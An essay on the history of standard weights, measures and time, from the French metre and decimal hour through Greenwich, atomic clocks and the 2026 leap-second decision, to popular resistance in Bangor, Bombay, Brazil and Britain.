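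The political scientist James C. Scott, who drew heavily on Kula in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), reports an estimate that the bushel used for one French feudal due grew by a third between 1674 and 1716. Custom fixed the number of bushels and everyone remembered it, so it was easier for a lord to change the size of the vessel. Peasants could object if an old bushel survived for comparison, but the lord often kept the official one, and his own court might hear the complaint. Peasants cheated too, for example by paying in damp or dirty grain. Complaints leave more records than fair dealing does, so Kula's evidence probably overstates how often lords cheated.

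### France, from 1789 to 1840

In *The Measure of All Things* (2002), the historian Ken Alder cites a contemporary estimate that France before the Revolution had about 250,000 different units under some 800 names. In the spring of 1789, assemblies across the country drew up lists of grievances for the king. The historian Witold Kula found that these lists very often asked for uniform measures, sometimes in the slogan "one king, one law, one weight, one measure". Many of these complaints were about lords. Some villages wanted a single measure for the kingdom, while others would have accepted the measure of the nearest market town.

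In 1790 the National Assembly abolished the lords' rights over weights and measures, but this left the local units in place. The following year the Academy of Sciences persuaded the Assembly to adopt a new unit of length, one ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator. The academicians wanted a unit taken from nature because it would belong to no province or nation. In 1792 two astronomers, Jean-Baptiste Delambre and Pierre Méchain, began surveying the line from Dunkirk to Barcelona to work out the new unit's length. War, arrests and bad weather delayed them, and they finished in 1798.

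The government adopted a provisional metre in August 1793 without waiting for them, using an older survey. A law of April 1795 established the modern names, including the litre and the gram, but dropped the deadline for using them. In December 1799 another law fixed the final metre as the length of a platinum bar, about 0.3 millimetres shorter than the provisional one.

Alder found that Méchain hid a discrepancy in his Barcelona observations and was tormented by it for the rest of his life. The metre bar is about 0.2 millimetres shorter than intended, mostly because the Earth is less regular than the astronomers had assumed. This made no practical difference, because France kept the bar as its standard. In principle anyone could have checked the metre against the Earth, though that had taken two experts nearly seven years. From 1799 the metre was a convention, and people checked a ruler by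 comparing it with a copy of the bar.

According to Alder, Paris needed about 500,000 metre sticks when the metre became compulsory there, but a month later the workshops had made only 25,000. The government set marble metres into walls around the city so that people could check their own sticks, and one is still there in the rue de Vaugirard.

The metric system became compulsory throughout France in 1801, but many people went on using the old units. In 1812 Napoleon's government allowed retailers to use "customary measures", which had old names but metric values. The new foot was a third of a metre, and the new pound was 500 grams. The old Paris foot had been 32.5 centimetres and the old Paris pound 489.5 grams, so the new units were within three per cent of those Parisian shoppers knew. Shoppers could also divide them into halves, quarters and thirds. Public offices and wholesale trade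 kept the decimal system, and schools went on teaching it. The state had given up the metric names and decimal divisions in retail trade, but it still set the size of each unit.

A law of 1837 ended the compromise. From 1 January 1840 only metric units were legal in trade, and using others carried a penalty. By then the government could enforce a rule much better than in the 1790s. Inspectors in each district held copies that traced back, through other copies, to the platinum bar in Paris. Every year they checked shopkeepers' weights and stamped them with a new letter. A customer couldn't tell whether a weight was two grams light, but could see whether it had that year's letter. Since 1833, the law had also required every primary school to teach the legal system of weights and measures, so from the 1840s more and more customers had learned it as children.

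Even this took a long time. The historian Eugen Weber, in *Peasants into Frenchmen* (1976), found country people still using old local units late in the nineteenth century, and prosecutions for doing so went on for decades.

### Why the metre lasted and the decimal hour did not

The same revolutionaries made time decimal. A decree of November 1793 divided the day into ten hours, each hour into a hundred minutes and each minute into a hundred seconds. A decimal hour lasted 2 hours and 24 minutes of ordinary time, and a decimal minute 86.4 seconds. The new hours became compulsory in September 1794, but less than seven months later the law of April 1795 that established the litre and the gram suspended decimal time indefinitely.

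The most important difference is that the hour was already uniform. French towns disagreed about when noon was, which decimal time did not fix, but they all divided the day into 24 hours. Replacing hundreds of local bushels with one litre let a buyer in Lyon understand a price in Rouen. Decimal time only made some sums easier, and it cut France off from neighbours who kept the old hour.

Changing the hours also meant fitting a clock with a new dial and new gears, and its owner got nothing in return, whereas a shopkeeper could just buy a set of brass weights. The government had less to gain from new hours than from new measures, because it taxed land and requisitioned grain but collected nothing by the hour. The deputy Claude-Antoine Prieur, who worked on the metric laws, argued for suspending the new hours, saying they were of little use to most people and could turn them against the rest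 of the reform. The old hours were also harder to police than false weights, which an inspector could confiscate from a market stall, because people could keep using them in conversation and in their heads.

Decimal time probably also suffered from its link with the revolutionary calendar, which replaced the seven-day week with one of ten days. One day off in ten meant about 36 a year instead of 52, and most of them did not fall on a Sunday. Officials tried much harder to enforce the calendar than the decimal clock, and the calendar lasted until the end of 1805. It still failed, so stricter enforcement would probably not have saved the decimal hour.

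In 1795 hardly anyone used either the metre or the ten-hour day. The metre survived because later governments revived it, including monarchies that rejected almost everything else the French Revolution had done. Uniform measures helped them collect taxes and supply armies, but these governments had no use for a ten-hour day.

### Legibility

Governments wanted what Scott calls legibility. A society is legible to a government when officials far away can read the facts they need from records in a standard form. Local measures were clear to the people who used them, but not to anyone else. If a royal official heard in a bad year that wheat cost 12 sous a bushel in one town and 15 in another, he might send grain to the second town. But if the first town's bushel held 30 litres and the second's held 40, wheat would cost 0.4 sous a litre in the first and 0.375 in the second, so he would have sent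 grain to the town where it cost less.

Scott puts the metre alongside other projects with the same aim, such as permanent surnames and land registers. He argues that these simplifications keep what the state needs to know and discard local knowledge. A field's area is convenient for a tax collector, but he would have learned how good the land was from the seed it takes and the days of work it needs.

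Alder argues that the scientists behind the metre also wanted to get people into the habit of comparing prices. Under the old system, a seller whose costs rose could often reduce the quantity and keep the customary price. Uniform measures fixed the quantity, so the price had to change instead, and buyers and sellers became used to bargaining over it. In his account, the reformers treated the complaints of 1789 as a mandate for a system that hardly anyone had asked for, with unfamiliar names and a unit derived from the size of the Earth.

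Peasants had themselves asked for one measure. Scott quotes one of their petitions, but their request is hard to explain with a theory about what officials want to see. A uniform bushel makes the peasant's harvest legible to the state, but it also lets the peasant check the lord's rent by taking the vessel to an inspector or comparing it with the one in the next village. People who have to deal with a powerful neighbour may prefer a distant authority that treats everyone's bushel the same way.

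The metre, however, did little to end the lords' abuses. The revolutionary government abolished the remaining feudal dues without compensation in July 1793, two weeks before it adopted the provisional metre. By the time anyone had a metric measure, the rents that lords had raised by changing the bushel no longer existed, although ordinary landlords still collected rents in grain. The peasants of 1789 had complained both that the lord controlled the measure and that measures differed from place to place. The first complaint was more urgent for most of them, and the state could have dealt with it by inspecting the old local bushels.

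A uniform measure transfers the power to define a bushel from one authority to another. Whether ordinary people benefit depends on whether the new authority has less reason to cheat than the old one, and on what they can do if it cheats.

### Governments share the keeper's job

By the 1860s scientists and traders in several countries used the metre, but France kept the bar that defined it. Astronomers and surveyors elsewhere in Europe wanted better copies and a say in how they were made. In 1875 twenty governments sent delegates to Paris, and on 20 May seventeen of them signed the Metre Convention. The treaty set up a laboratory just outside Paris, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), which all the members pay for. A committee of scientists supervises the BIPM under the authority of the General Conference on Weights and Measures, where the governments' delegates vote.

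The makers of the new international metre copied the old French bar in a harder alloy instead of measuring the Earth again. In 1889 the first General Conference distributed the other copies among the member countries by drawing lots, and adopted a metal cylinder as the kilogram. Until 2019 that cylinder defined the kilogram, so if it lost a little mass, everything else in the universe officially became heavier. The BIPM found that the cylinder and its copies drifted apart by about 50 millionths of a gram over a century, but nobody could tell which of them had changed.

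The treaty gave its members a common reference and left its use to each country. The United States signed in 1875 and has defined its yard and pound by the metre and the kilogram since 1893. American shops still sell by the pound, but an international body ultimately controls the size of that unit.

In October 1884 delegates from 25 countries met in Washington to choose a prime meridian, the line from which the world would count longitude. The American delegation included Cleveland Abbe, who had wanted towns to give up local time, and William Allen, who had organised the railways' zones the year before. Sandford Fleming, a Canadian railway engineer, pointed out that ships carrying 72 per cent of the world's tonnage already navigated by Greenwich. Another meridian would have worked as well, but most sailors would have had to replace their charts. The delegates rejected France's proposal for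 a neutral line that crossed no great power. They then chose Greenwich by 22 votes to one, with Santo Domingo against and France and Brazil abstaining.

The delegates could only recommend this to their governments. They didn't create the world's time zones, though many popular accounts say they did. They agreed that the new universal day should not interfere with local time. At France's request, they also expressed the hope that studies of decimal time would resume.

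The conference dissolved after a month. It left no laboratory, budget or regular meetings, and countries adopted Greenwich time one by one over several decades. France put the whole country on Paris time in 1891. A 1911 law defined French time as Paris time less 9 minutes and 21 seconds, which is Greenwich time, but did not mention Greenwich. Although its government had abstained on the principle, France accepted the convention because its ships, trains and telegraphs had to work with everyone else's.

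### From the Earth to the atom

In 1928 the International Astronomical Union recommended the name Universal Time for mean solar time at Greenwich, counted from midnight. The physicist Levine (2016), in *The history of time and frequency from antiquity to the present day*, describes how better clocks soon undermined it. William Shortt's pendulum clock, invented in 1921, kept time to about a thousandth of a second a day, steadily enough to reveal that the length of the day varies. Berlin's mathematicians had adopted mean solar time because the sun's apparent motion was irregular, but mean solar time turned out to be irregular too.

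In the 1950s the British physicist Louis Essen built the first practical clock regulated by caesium atoms, which respond to microwaves of one precise frequency. According to *How Atomic Clocks Have Changed Our World*, a history from the US standards institute NIST, Essen tied his clock to the old second with the help of William Markowitz, an astronomer at the US Naval Observatory. For nearly three years, Markowitz measured the astronomical second with a special camera while Essen counted the caesium oscillations in the same interval. Their figure became the official definition of the second in 1967.

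Laboratories in many countries run their own atomic clocks and send comparisons to the BIPM, which combines them into Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), so no single clock sets the world's time. Each laboratory then steers its clocks towards UTC. NIST's time rarely differs from it by more than a few billionths of a second. As with James Hamblet's three observatories, a fault in one country's clocks shows up when they are compared with the others. But only specialists can make the comparison, and the NIST history acknowledges that atomic clocks have made everyone else depend on experts for the time.

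Official time still depended partly on the Earth's rotation after timekeepers adopted atomic clocks. From 1972, they added a leap second to UTC whenever it threatened to drift more than 0.9 seconds from the time given by the Earth's rotation. If the average day is two thousandths of a second longer than 86,400 atomic seconds, the gap grows to a full second in 500 days. The leap second appeared on clocks as 23:59:60, just before midnight. Timekeepers have added 27 leap seconds, the last on 31 December 2016. Jordan News' *The leap second will be retired (a decade from now)* reports that they also added ten seconds at the start, so UTC is now 37 seconds behind uninterrupted atomic time.

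### The end of the leap second

Programmers disliked the leap second because the Earth's rotation is hard to predict, so timekeepers could give only about six months' notice. Software that assumes every minute has 60 seconds may fail when one has 61. The 2012 leap second disrupted LinkedIn, Reddit and the airline Qantas (Dickinson, 2026, *The Leap Second is History. Long Live the 'Leap Hour'*). Meta and other large technology companies called for leap seconds to be abolished (荆, 2026, *投票在即 闰秒或将被取消？*).

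Some companies had meanwhile found ways to avoid inserting a leap second all at once. Google slows its clocks slightly from noon to noon, spreading the extra second over 24 hours. At midnight, its time differs from UTC by half a second. Other companies have used different periods, so on the day of a leap second their clocks disagreed with one another as well as with official time. Like the railways before 1883, each company had an internal time that suited its own operations.

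Timekeeping laboratories had argued about leap seconds since around 2000, before the companies wanted a change. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that had set the leap-second rule, put off a decision in 2012 and again in 2015. In 2018 the General Conference adopted a formal definition of UTC. According to an ITU document, the agency and the BIPM signed a memorandum in 2020 on their respective expertise.

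On 18 November 2022 the General Conference voted to widen the permitted gap. The Independent's *Leap second to be finally scrapped after decades of disruption* credits the technology companies' campaign, though government delegates cast the votes. Briefly's *Global timekeepers vote to scrap leap second by 2035* names the United States and France among the countries that led the change. Russia had asked for a later date because its navigation satellites keep time that includes leap seconds.

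In BIPM's *Resolution 4*, adopted in 2022, the members decided to raise the limit in or before 2035. They did not set the new limit, but asked the committee of scientists to consult the ITU and other affected organisations and return with a proposal in 2026. The new limit had to keep UTC continuous for at least a century. The members also wanted a schedule for reviewing it, so that the Conference could keep deciding whether it was acceptable.

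By 2026 the matter had become more urgent because the Earth's rotation had recently sped up. If that continued, timekeepers would have to remove a second, known as a negative leap second, for the first time. A 2025 report by the international service that monitors the Earth's rotation put the chance of this at 30 per cent by 2035, according to 荆. Blick's *Il ne sera plus jamais 23:59:60 sur votre téléphone* (2026), an AFP news agency report, quotes a warning to the Conference from Douglas Arnold, who chairs the group behind a standard for synchronising computer networks. He said simulations had shown that many devices handled a negative leap second incorrectly, and that power grids, transport and finance could suffer numerous failures.

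In March the committee set 20 May 2027 as the starting date, according to BIPM's *Session I of the 115th meeting of the CIPM* (2026). It also decided that countries could join the discussion online but had to vote in person. The delegates met at Versailles on 15 October 2026 and adopted the proposal. *国际计量局通过决议* (钟, 2026) reports that a majority of member states voted in favour. From May 2027, UTC will run without leap seconds until it differs by one hour from time based on the Earth's rotation. The starting date is the anniversary of the Metre Convention and about eight years before the deadline set in 2022.

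Estimates of how long an hour's gap will take to build up vary widely. Patrizia Tavella, head of the BIPM's time department, said more than 3,000 years, according to 荆. A rough calculation gives a shorter time. Dickinson puts the long-term lengthening of the day at 2.3 thousandths of a second per century. If the day is exactly 86,400 seconds long now, the gap after *t* centuries is half of 0.0023 × 36,525 × *t*², or about 42*t*² seconds, which reaches 3,600 seconds in a little over nine centuries. Irregular changes inside the Earth could lengthen or shorten this considerably, but nobody alive today will see a leap hour.

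Few people will notice the drift, because mean time and time zones already put most clocks several minutes or more away from the sun. It will mainly affect specialists who used UTC as a stand-in for the angle of the Earth. At the equator, a sailor who finds longitude from the stars can be about 400 metres out if the time is off by 0.9 seconds, but almost 28 kilometres out if it is off by a minute. These specialists will need a published correction, which timekeepers already issue. David Herald of the International Occultation Timing Association told Dickinson that a strictly uniform time also helps astronomers, because it lets them reliably predict events such as those of Jupiter's moons years in advance.

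The metrologists wanted the change for their own reasons, and Arnold's warning concerned power grids and transport as much as websites, so this was not simply a case of technology companies getting their way over governments. But the companies, unlike the sailor, could stop using UTC. GPS time, which the US military runs, has no leap seconds, and any engineer with a receiver can use it. Levine, who helped draft the 2022 resolution, said it was important to protect UTC because it is a worldwide community effort. The General Conference's authority over time depends partly on the people who run large systems continuing to use UTC.

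The vote also changed the law in some countries without a vote in their legislatures. Since 2007, a US statute has based American time on UTC as maintained through the General Conference, subject to adjustment by the Secretary of Commerce. By naming the body that would decide, Congress approved the end of the leap second in advance, whereas it had ratified the railways' time zones long after the railways adopted them. Britain's legal time is still Greenwich mean time, which is mean solar time, but its clocks and radio signals follow UTC. The difference has never been more than 0.9 seconds, but from 2027 it will be allowed to grow beyond that.

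## Why people resisted, and what resistance changed

Few people outside some technical professions noticed the vote to end the leap second, because it changed nothing in their daily lives. Earlier changes to clocks and weights affected when people got up, how long they worked and what they got for their money, and some people refused to accept them.

Resistance means trying to stop a new standard or opt out of it. Indifferent people carry on as before because the change hasn't reached them or doesn't matter to them. In both cases the clocks still show the old time, so historians can tell resistance from indifference only when someone recorded a reason.

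Some people objected that the changes were unfair, because a change that helped merchants and travellers could lengthen a labourer's day. Others wanted their own council to keep the power to decide. Some distrusted whoever was behind the standard, such as a railway company or a colonial government. Others believed the new rule went against nature or God, so nobody had the right to make it. A single petition or speech often combined several of these objections.

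Reformers tended to think their opponents simply failed to see the benefit. Lasker, in *Standard Time Had a Rough Time in Bangor*, quotes a *New York Times* editorial of 18 November 1883, which predicted that once everyone had the new time, "all intelligent persons will ask why the change was not made years ago". If the reformers were right, opposition should have faded as people got used to a new standard, and it should have been no stronger among those who stood to lose from it.

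### Bangor

Bangor, Maine, was a lumber port of sixteen or seventeen thousand people near the edge of the new eastern zone, and its local time was almost 25 minutes ahead of standard time. On 6 November 1883, twelve days before the railways switched, the city council voted unanimously to adopt standard time, but six days later the mayor, Frederick Cummings, vetoed the ordinance.

Cummings was a successful businessman who had served with distinction in the Civil War, and Lasker doesn't regard him as a reactionary. In his veto message, Cummings put the difference between local and standard time at 24 minutes and 56¾ seconds, and argued that it would be false to call any moment other than local noon "noon". He also questioned whether a council could alter customs "handed down from time immemorial".

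But Mayor Cummings was defending local mean time, which also differs from sun time. In mid-February the sun was highest over Bangor at about 12:14 by local clocks and 11:49 by standard time, so for part of the winter the railways' standard time was slightly closer to sun time than local mean time was.

The strongest local advocate of standard time was Payson Tucker, general manager of the Maine Central Railroad. His opponents said they were defending "God Almighty's time" against "Payson Tucker's time", which combined a religious objection with distrust of the railway.

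The city had four main public clocks. On the morning of Sunday 18 November, the Congregational and Universalist churches stopped theirs at 11:05 and waited about 25 minutes to restart them on standard time. The city-owned clock on a bank building in Mercantile Square stayed on local time.

The Unitarian church had agreed to set its clock to standard time if its parish committee consented, but one member refused. That evening a prankster changed the clock anyway, and in the morning someone set it back. The city had paid for the clock in 1852, so it was unclear who could decide what time it showed. On Monday the church's standing committee voted to relieve the city of responsibility for the clock, and put it on standard time.

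The council met that night in a crowded room to reconsider the veto. Four Republican aldermen voted to override it and three Democrats voted to sustain it. An override needed two-thirds, so the veto stood. The council had been unanimous thirteen days earlier, so the Democrats had evidently changed sides to support their mayor.

Despite the veto, the trains, the post office and the banks used standard time, while the schools and the register of deeds kept local time. The Opera House announced that its doors would open at seven by standard time, or about 7:25 local time. People making an appointment had to say which time they meant and remember which clocks showed it. The *Railroad Gazette* remarked that Bangor would have to travel by the new time "whether it eats and sleeps by it or not".

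On 1 January the council, at the request of several prominent citizens, voted to change the clock in Mercantile Square, and Cummings vetoed that too. He wrote that only sixteen people had asked for the change, that less than a quarter of the public supported it, and that it was unjust to everyone who worked ten hours a day.

Both of Bangor's newspapers favoured standard time, including the one that supported the mayor's party. That paper reprinted a Boston editorial friendly to him under the heading "The Mayor's Single Newspaper Supporter". But when the council put the question to a vote on 10 March 1884, only about 15 per cent of voters chose standard time, so Cummings had, if anything, overestimated its support. Standard time lost most heavily in the wards with the most working-class residents.

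Lasker thinks these voters feared a longer working day. Switching to standard time would not by itself have lengthened it, but with two times in use, an employer could have repeated the trick Dundee mill workers complained of, starting work by local time and stopping it by standard time to gain 25 minutes a day. Lasker records no employer who did this, but the fear was reasonable in a town whose clocks showed different times. Even under an honest employer, the same hours by standard time would have ended 25 minutes later by the sun, which meant more work after dark in a Maine winter.

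The vote suggests that resisters understood the benefit of standard time. By March they had lived with both times for almost four months, and opposition was strongest among those with most reason to expect a loss. A labourer who rarely left town gained little from standard time beyond no longer having to subtract 25 minutes before catching a train. Bangor's residents could coordinate with one another perfectly well if every clock there showed local time. The businesses around Mercantile Square had more to gain because they dealt with firms elsewhere, and they were the ones who petitioned.

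Popular retellings have added to the story. Bangor Daily News (2018) reports that Cummings threatened to arrest anyone who changed the clocks, and that the clocks continued to show different times until 1887. Lasker, who worked from contemporary newspapers, found no record of threats and reports that all the public clocks returned to local time in the week of the vote.

The Bangor Daily News also suggests that Cummings lost re-election because of his stand. He finished 21 votes behind the leading candidate, out of 3,324 cast, and lost the runoff. But even in the wards where he did worst, more than three-quarters of voters supported local time, so many people must have agreed with him about the clocks and voted for somebody else.

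In early 1887 the state legislature adopted standard time for all of Maine. The societies that controlled Bangor's public clocks asked the new mayor, Charles Bragg, to change them. Bragg, remembering the referendum, consulted the city solicitor and several other lawyers, who all advised that the law left him no choice. The city switched to standard time on 17 April. In his annual address, Bragg thanked citizens for supporting an officer's duty even when it was "contrary to their personal wishes", which suggests that many had not changed their minds.

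### Bombay Time

In Bombay, now Mumbai, the dispute over clock time lasted almost seventy years. From about 1870, India's railways and telegraphs kept the time of Madras, the site of the government observatory. Madras time was about half an hour ahead of Bombay's. According to Yıldız's *The Politics of Time in Colonial Bombay*, the city managed with both times fairly easily until 1881, when the governor, James Fergusson, ordered government offices to use Madras time.

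ASAP Connect's *Where Was Time*, drawing on work by the historian Vanessa Ogle, reports that Fergusson had missed a train because of the confusion. Yıldız treats this as a rumour spread among people who thought the order pointless. After strong protests, the government restored local time in 1883.

Accounts of the vote over the university's clock tower differ. ASAP Connect dates the dispute to 1906, but Live History India's *When Setting the Clock Divided the Subcontinent* and Homegrown's *Clock Blocked* date it to 1883. The earlier date is more likely, because the rival to Bombay Time in both accounts is Madras time, which Indian Standard Time replaced in 1906. Only Homegrown gives a vote count, 34 to 7 for Bombay Time. Daily Hindu Editorials' *A Brief History of Time* (2018) calls the vote a referendum, but Live History India places the debate in the university's senate, so the vote was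 not citywide.

The money for lighting the clock at night became part of the dispute. Live History India reports that the municipality offered to pay half the cost if the clock showed Bombay Time, and that the government made the same offer for Madras time. According to Daily Hindu Editorials, the government then cut off its funds because the clock showed "unofficial time". The government apparently couldn't order the university to change its clock, so it tried to stop the clock from being lit at night.

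Indian Standard Time took effect on 1 January 1906, five and a half hours ahead of Greenwich and 39 minutes ahead of Bombay's local time. A few months earlier, the viceroy, Lord Curzon, had outraged much of India by partitioning the province of Bengal, so many people in Bombay saw the new time as his doing too.

The objections in Bombay included almost every complaint made elsewhere. Merchants petitioned against the change in the autumn of 1905. Pherozeshah Mehta, a prominent early nationalist, opposed it as a threat to local autonomy. A petition of 28 December claimed that standard time was "against the principles of modern science". Another pointed out that mosques gave the call to the second daily prayer at 12:30, which under the new time would be 11:51 by the old, before the sun had passed overhead. The mosques could have kept to the sun by moving the call to 1:09, but then they, and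 everyone else with a customary hour, would have had to change their timetables to keep doing things at the same time of day. Neatorama's *The Long History of ‘Bombay Time’* (2021) reports that one petition to restore Bombay Time had about 15,000 signatures.

### The strike at the Jacob Sassoon Mill

Many of the cotton mill workers who fought standard time had earlier demanded fixed working hours. In the 1880s few mill workers had watches, there were no public clocks in their part of the city, and the municipality had banned factory whistles because of the noise. Some workers arrived long before opening time and slept near the gates for fear of being late. In 1889 about 6,000 mill workers petitioned the government for "a fixed and uniform hour of attendance", with work starting at 6:30, a half-hour break at noon and every Sunday off.

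The owners preferred vaguer hours. Demand for yarn rose and fell sharply, and Yıldız argues that a fixed day would have limited production in busy periods and forced mills to pay idle workers in slack ones. An official committee found in 1890 that many mills promised workers half an hour's rest but signalled them to restart ten or fifteen minutes early.

In January 1906, 4,500 workers at the Jacob Sassoon Mill went on strike. The owner thought the strike irrational, because the new hours were the same as the old ones in relation to the sun. But the workers had other reasons to be suspicious. A few weeks earlier they had persuaded the managers to cancel overtime, and on the next payday they found their wages reduced. The company had also installed electric light, so darkness no longer limited the working day and only the clock did. The strikers demanded hours "from six to six Bombay time"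 and no work by electric light.

Workers at other mills complained that the new time added 45 minutes to their day. The complaint was plausible, since a mill that started by standard time and stopped by Bombay Time would have gained 39 minutes, but Yıldız doesn't show that any mill did this. The *Indian Textile Journal* blamed "certain demagogues" for persuading workers that standard time would rob them. The strikers may have misjudged this owner's plans. But people who had petitioned for fixed clock hours seventeen years earlier plainly understood what a clock was for, and in both disputes they wanted to stop employers from taking time without paying for it.

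During the strike, workers stoned the mill and smashed its clock. The owner gave in, and so did the owners of other mills. The working day at Jacob Sassoon would start at six by Bombay Time, which was 6:39 by standard time. Yıldız writes that Bombay's mills kept using Bombay Time after that.

### Forty-four years of two clocks

The elected municipal corporation was less consistent than the strikers. A caption in Homegrown records that it voted for standard time on 5 October 1905, but it must have reversed itself, because its clocks kept Bombay Time for decades. Live History India and ASAP Connect both quote the historian Jim Masselos, who describes how the clock on the Victoria Terminus railway station showed standard time while the municipal clocks across the square showed Bombay Time. Invitations carried the letters "BT" or "ST" after the hour. The Otago Daily Times (1929), a New Zealand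 newspaper, reported that the municipal clocks were causing much confusion.

Some people benefited from having two times. According to Live History India, Indian bankers and brokers who worked by Bombay Time could stay open later than their European competitors. If an Indian firm and a European firm each closed at five by their own clocks, the Indian firm closed 39 minutes later.

The dispute almost certainly ended in 1950, although Live History India and ASAP Connect give 1955. Chopra (2024), in *The IST story*, gives the date as 14 March 1950 and quotes a *Times of India* report that the municipal offices put their clocks forward "on Tuesday evening", ending a 44-year-old "battle of the clocks". That day was a Tuesday, and it came 44 years after 1906.

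The date helps to show how much the resistance depended on who had introduced the standard. Independence came in August 1947, and the new national government left the decision to the provinces. Calcutta, which had also kept its own time, changed within weeks. Bombay took another two and a half years, so dislike of the British can't have been the only reason. But the corporation had held out for 41 years under British rule, and after independence it approved standard time unanimously. The 39-minute difference was as inconvenient as it had been in 1906, so it probably mattered a good deal that the time no longer seemed to be Curzon's.

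### Breaking the kilos in Brazil

An 1862 law gave Brazil ten years to change to the metric system, and the new weights became compulsory in 1873. Late in 1874, crowds in the market towns of Paraíba, in the north-east, began smashing the weights. The revolt, which became known as Quebra-Quilos ("break the kilos"), spread to Pernambuco, Rio Grande do Norte and Alagoas and lasted into early 1875.

Besides attacking the weights, the crowds refused to pay market taxes, drove off the collectors, and burned tax and legal records. Farmers already paid for the ground where they set out their goods, and councils now also charged for supplying or checking the new weights. Prices for cotton and sugar had fallen, so people had less money for these charges. A conscription law of September 1874 had alarmed families with sons. Many Catholics were also angry that the government had imprisoned the bishop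 of Olinda in a dispute over Freemasons in religious brotherhoods.

In an influential 1977 article, the historian Roderick Barman argued that the rebels were defending their livelihoods against new demands, not acting out of ignorance. People who paid a fee to have a new weight checked encountered the weight and the tax together. Smashing the weight was a way of refusing both, so the revolt does not show that people objected to the kilogram itself.

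Farmers also had reason to suspect the weights themselves. They sold cotton by the arroba, an old Portuguese unit of about 14.7 kilograms. If a buyer rounded it up to 15 kilograms and paid the same price per arroba, the farmer went unpaid for about 2 per cent of the crop. Few farmers could have checked the conversion at a market stall, and buyers had no reason to round down.

The rebels stopped tax collection in some markets for a few weeks, until the government sent troops. Soldiers punished some prisoners by sewing them into wet leather, which tightened as it dried. The metric system stayed, but Brazilian cattle dealers still quote prices by the arroba, which now means exactly 15 kilograms.

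### The metric martyrs

In Britain, shopkeepers fought the change to metric measures in court. From January 2000, traders had to weigh and price loose goods such as fruit in metric units. They could still show the price per pound beside the price per kilogram, and customers could still ask for a pound of bananas. Steven Thoburn, a greengrocer in Sunderland, kept using scales that weighed only in pounds and ounces. Inspectors cancelled the official stamps on the scales, and in 2001 a judge convicted him. Newspapers called Thoburn and four other traders with similar cases the "metric martyrs".

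Nobody accused Thoburn of giving short weight. He objected partly because his customers thought in pounds, but his lawyers' case was about who had the right to make the rule. A 1985 Act of Parliament had allowed both pounds and kilograms. Ministers later restricted the pound by regulation, using a power in the European Communities Act 1972 to bring British law into line with European directives. The lawyers argued that a later Act overrides an earlier one, so the 1985 Act had cancelled that power over the pound.

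In February 2002 the High Court ruled against the traders. Lord Justice Laws found no conflict between the two Acts. He added that the 1972 Act was a "constitutional" statute, which Parliament could repeal only by saying so expressly, and law students know the ruling mainly for this point.

Brussels was only partly responsible for the switch to the kilogram, though many of the traders' supporters blamed it. Britain began its official change to metric units in 1965, at industry's request, eight years before it joined the European Community. Still, European law set the timetable that led to Thoburn's prosecution.

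The European Union had planned to ban showing pounds and ounces beside metric units after 2009, but then allowed it indefinitely. The publicity may have helped, though exporters to the United States also wanted to keep dual labels.

After Britain left the European Union, its government asked the public in 2022 whether shops should be able to sell in imperial units alone. About 100,000 people replied, and almost 99 per cent preferred metric units, either alone or as the main measure. The respondents were not a random sample, but critics complained that the questions were slanted towards imperial units, which makes the result more striking. The government dropped the idea the following year. As in Bombay, much of the opposition seems to have disappeared once the distrusted authority was gone.

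### Most of the world took its time

Bombay and Bangor are well known because people there argued in public. Vanessa Ogle's *The Global Transformation of Time* (2015) uses government archives to trace standard time across many countries, and finds that it spread slowly and piecemeal. In an interview with Shenk for *Booked*, Ogle said there was no system of time zones outside Europe and North America until the middle of the twentieth century. Ogle thought historians had missed this because they tended to read the papers of observatories and international conferences, whose members wanted uniform time.

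Many governments adopted a single time for a country or colony but chose one that suited local daylight, so it might differ from Greenwich by a half-hour, a quarter-hour or twenty minutes. Wars and occupations changed the time again. In Japanese-occupied Singapore in 1944, a newspaper quoted in BiblioAsia's *Daylight Robbery* complained that many people had "not awakened to the hour" and still made appointments by the old local time instead of Tokyo time. They may have been resisting or may have found it easier not to change, and an occupier's newspaper is not a reliable source on their motives.

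Ogle credits the eventual success of hour-wide zones mainly to the Second World War and the growth of aviation. By then the campaigners who had first promoted them were long dead.

Ogle also gives some support to the idea that people misunderstood the change. In debates about summer time in the early twentieth century, many people assumed that if the clocks moved, meals, working hours and even railway timetables would have to move back to the same point of the day. Officials and legislators assumed this as well as workers, so the misunderstanding can't explain why some groups resisted and others didn't.

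A review of the book in E-International Relations criticises Ogle for seeing colonial disputes largely through administrators and local elites. This matters in Bombay, where the striking mill workers were worried about wages and electric light. Someone who read only the nationalist speeches would conclude that the city was defending its identity.

Opponents defeated a related reform, a world calendar in which every date would fall on the same weekday each year. Campaigners had promoted the idea since the late nineteenth century. A year of 365 days is 52 weeks and one day, so the leading plans put the extra day outside the week. If the year ended on a Saturday, a day with no name would follow, and then a Sunday. For a Jew or Seventh-day Adventist who kept every seventh day holy, the Sabbath would then fall on the calendar's Friday, and a year later on its Thursday. According to Penn Today,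 protests by Adventists, Jews and Muslims made governments too cautious to go ahead, and the movement faded in the 1930s and 1940s.

A religious objection to standard time had failed in Bangor, where people could still observe Sunday whichever clock they used. The calendar plan would have forced observant people to choose between their Sabbath and the working week, year after year. It also offered other people little, because much of the world already used the Gregorian calendar for business and railways did not need a new one.

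### What resistance won

| Dispute | What the resisters won | What went ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Bangor, 1883–87 | Three years of local time on the public clocks | Standard time for trains, post and banks |
| Bombay mills, 1906 | A start at 6:00 Bombay Time, and mills that kept Bombay Time | Standard time for railways and government offices |
| Bombay municipality, 1906–50 | 44 years of its own time on municipal clocks | The same |
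| Quebra-Quilos, 1874–75 | A few weeks without market taxes in some towns | The metric system |
| Metric martyrs, 2000–02 | Perhaps the permanent right to show pounds beside kilograms | The kilogram as the unit of trade |
| World calendar | Governments abandoned it | Nothing |

Resistance most often won a delay, which was worth having. Bangor, for example, kept local time for three years, or about nine hundred working days. People less often won concessions on how a standard applied, but these mattered more to those who got them. The Bombay strikers did not change Indian Standard Time, but they won the starting time they wanted.

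Governments also made easy concessions over names. Napoleon allowed a metric "pound", and the French law that adopted Greenwich time did not mention Greenwich. The Netherlands went further in 1816 and gave the new metric units old Dutch names, so for about half a century a *pond* was officially a kilogram. Familiar names made the change easier to accept but could also mislead, since the new *pond* weighed about twice as much as the old one.

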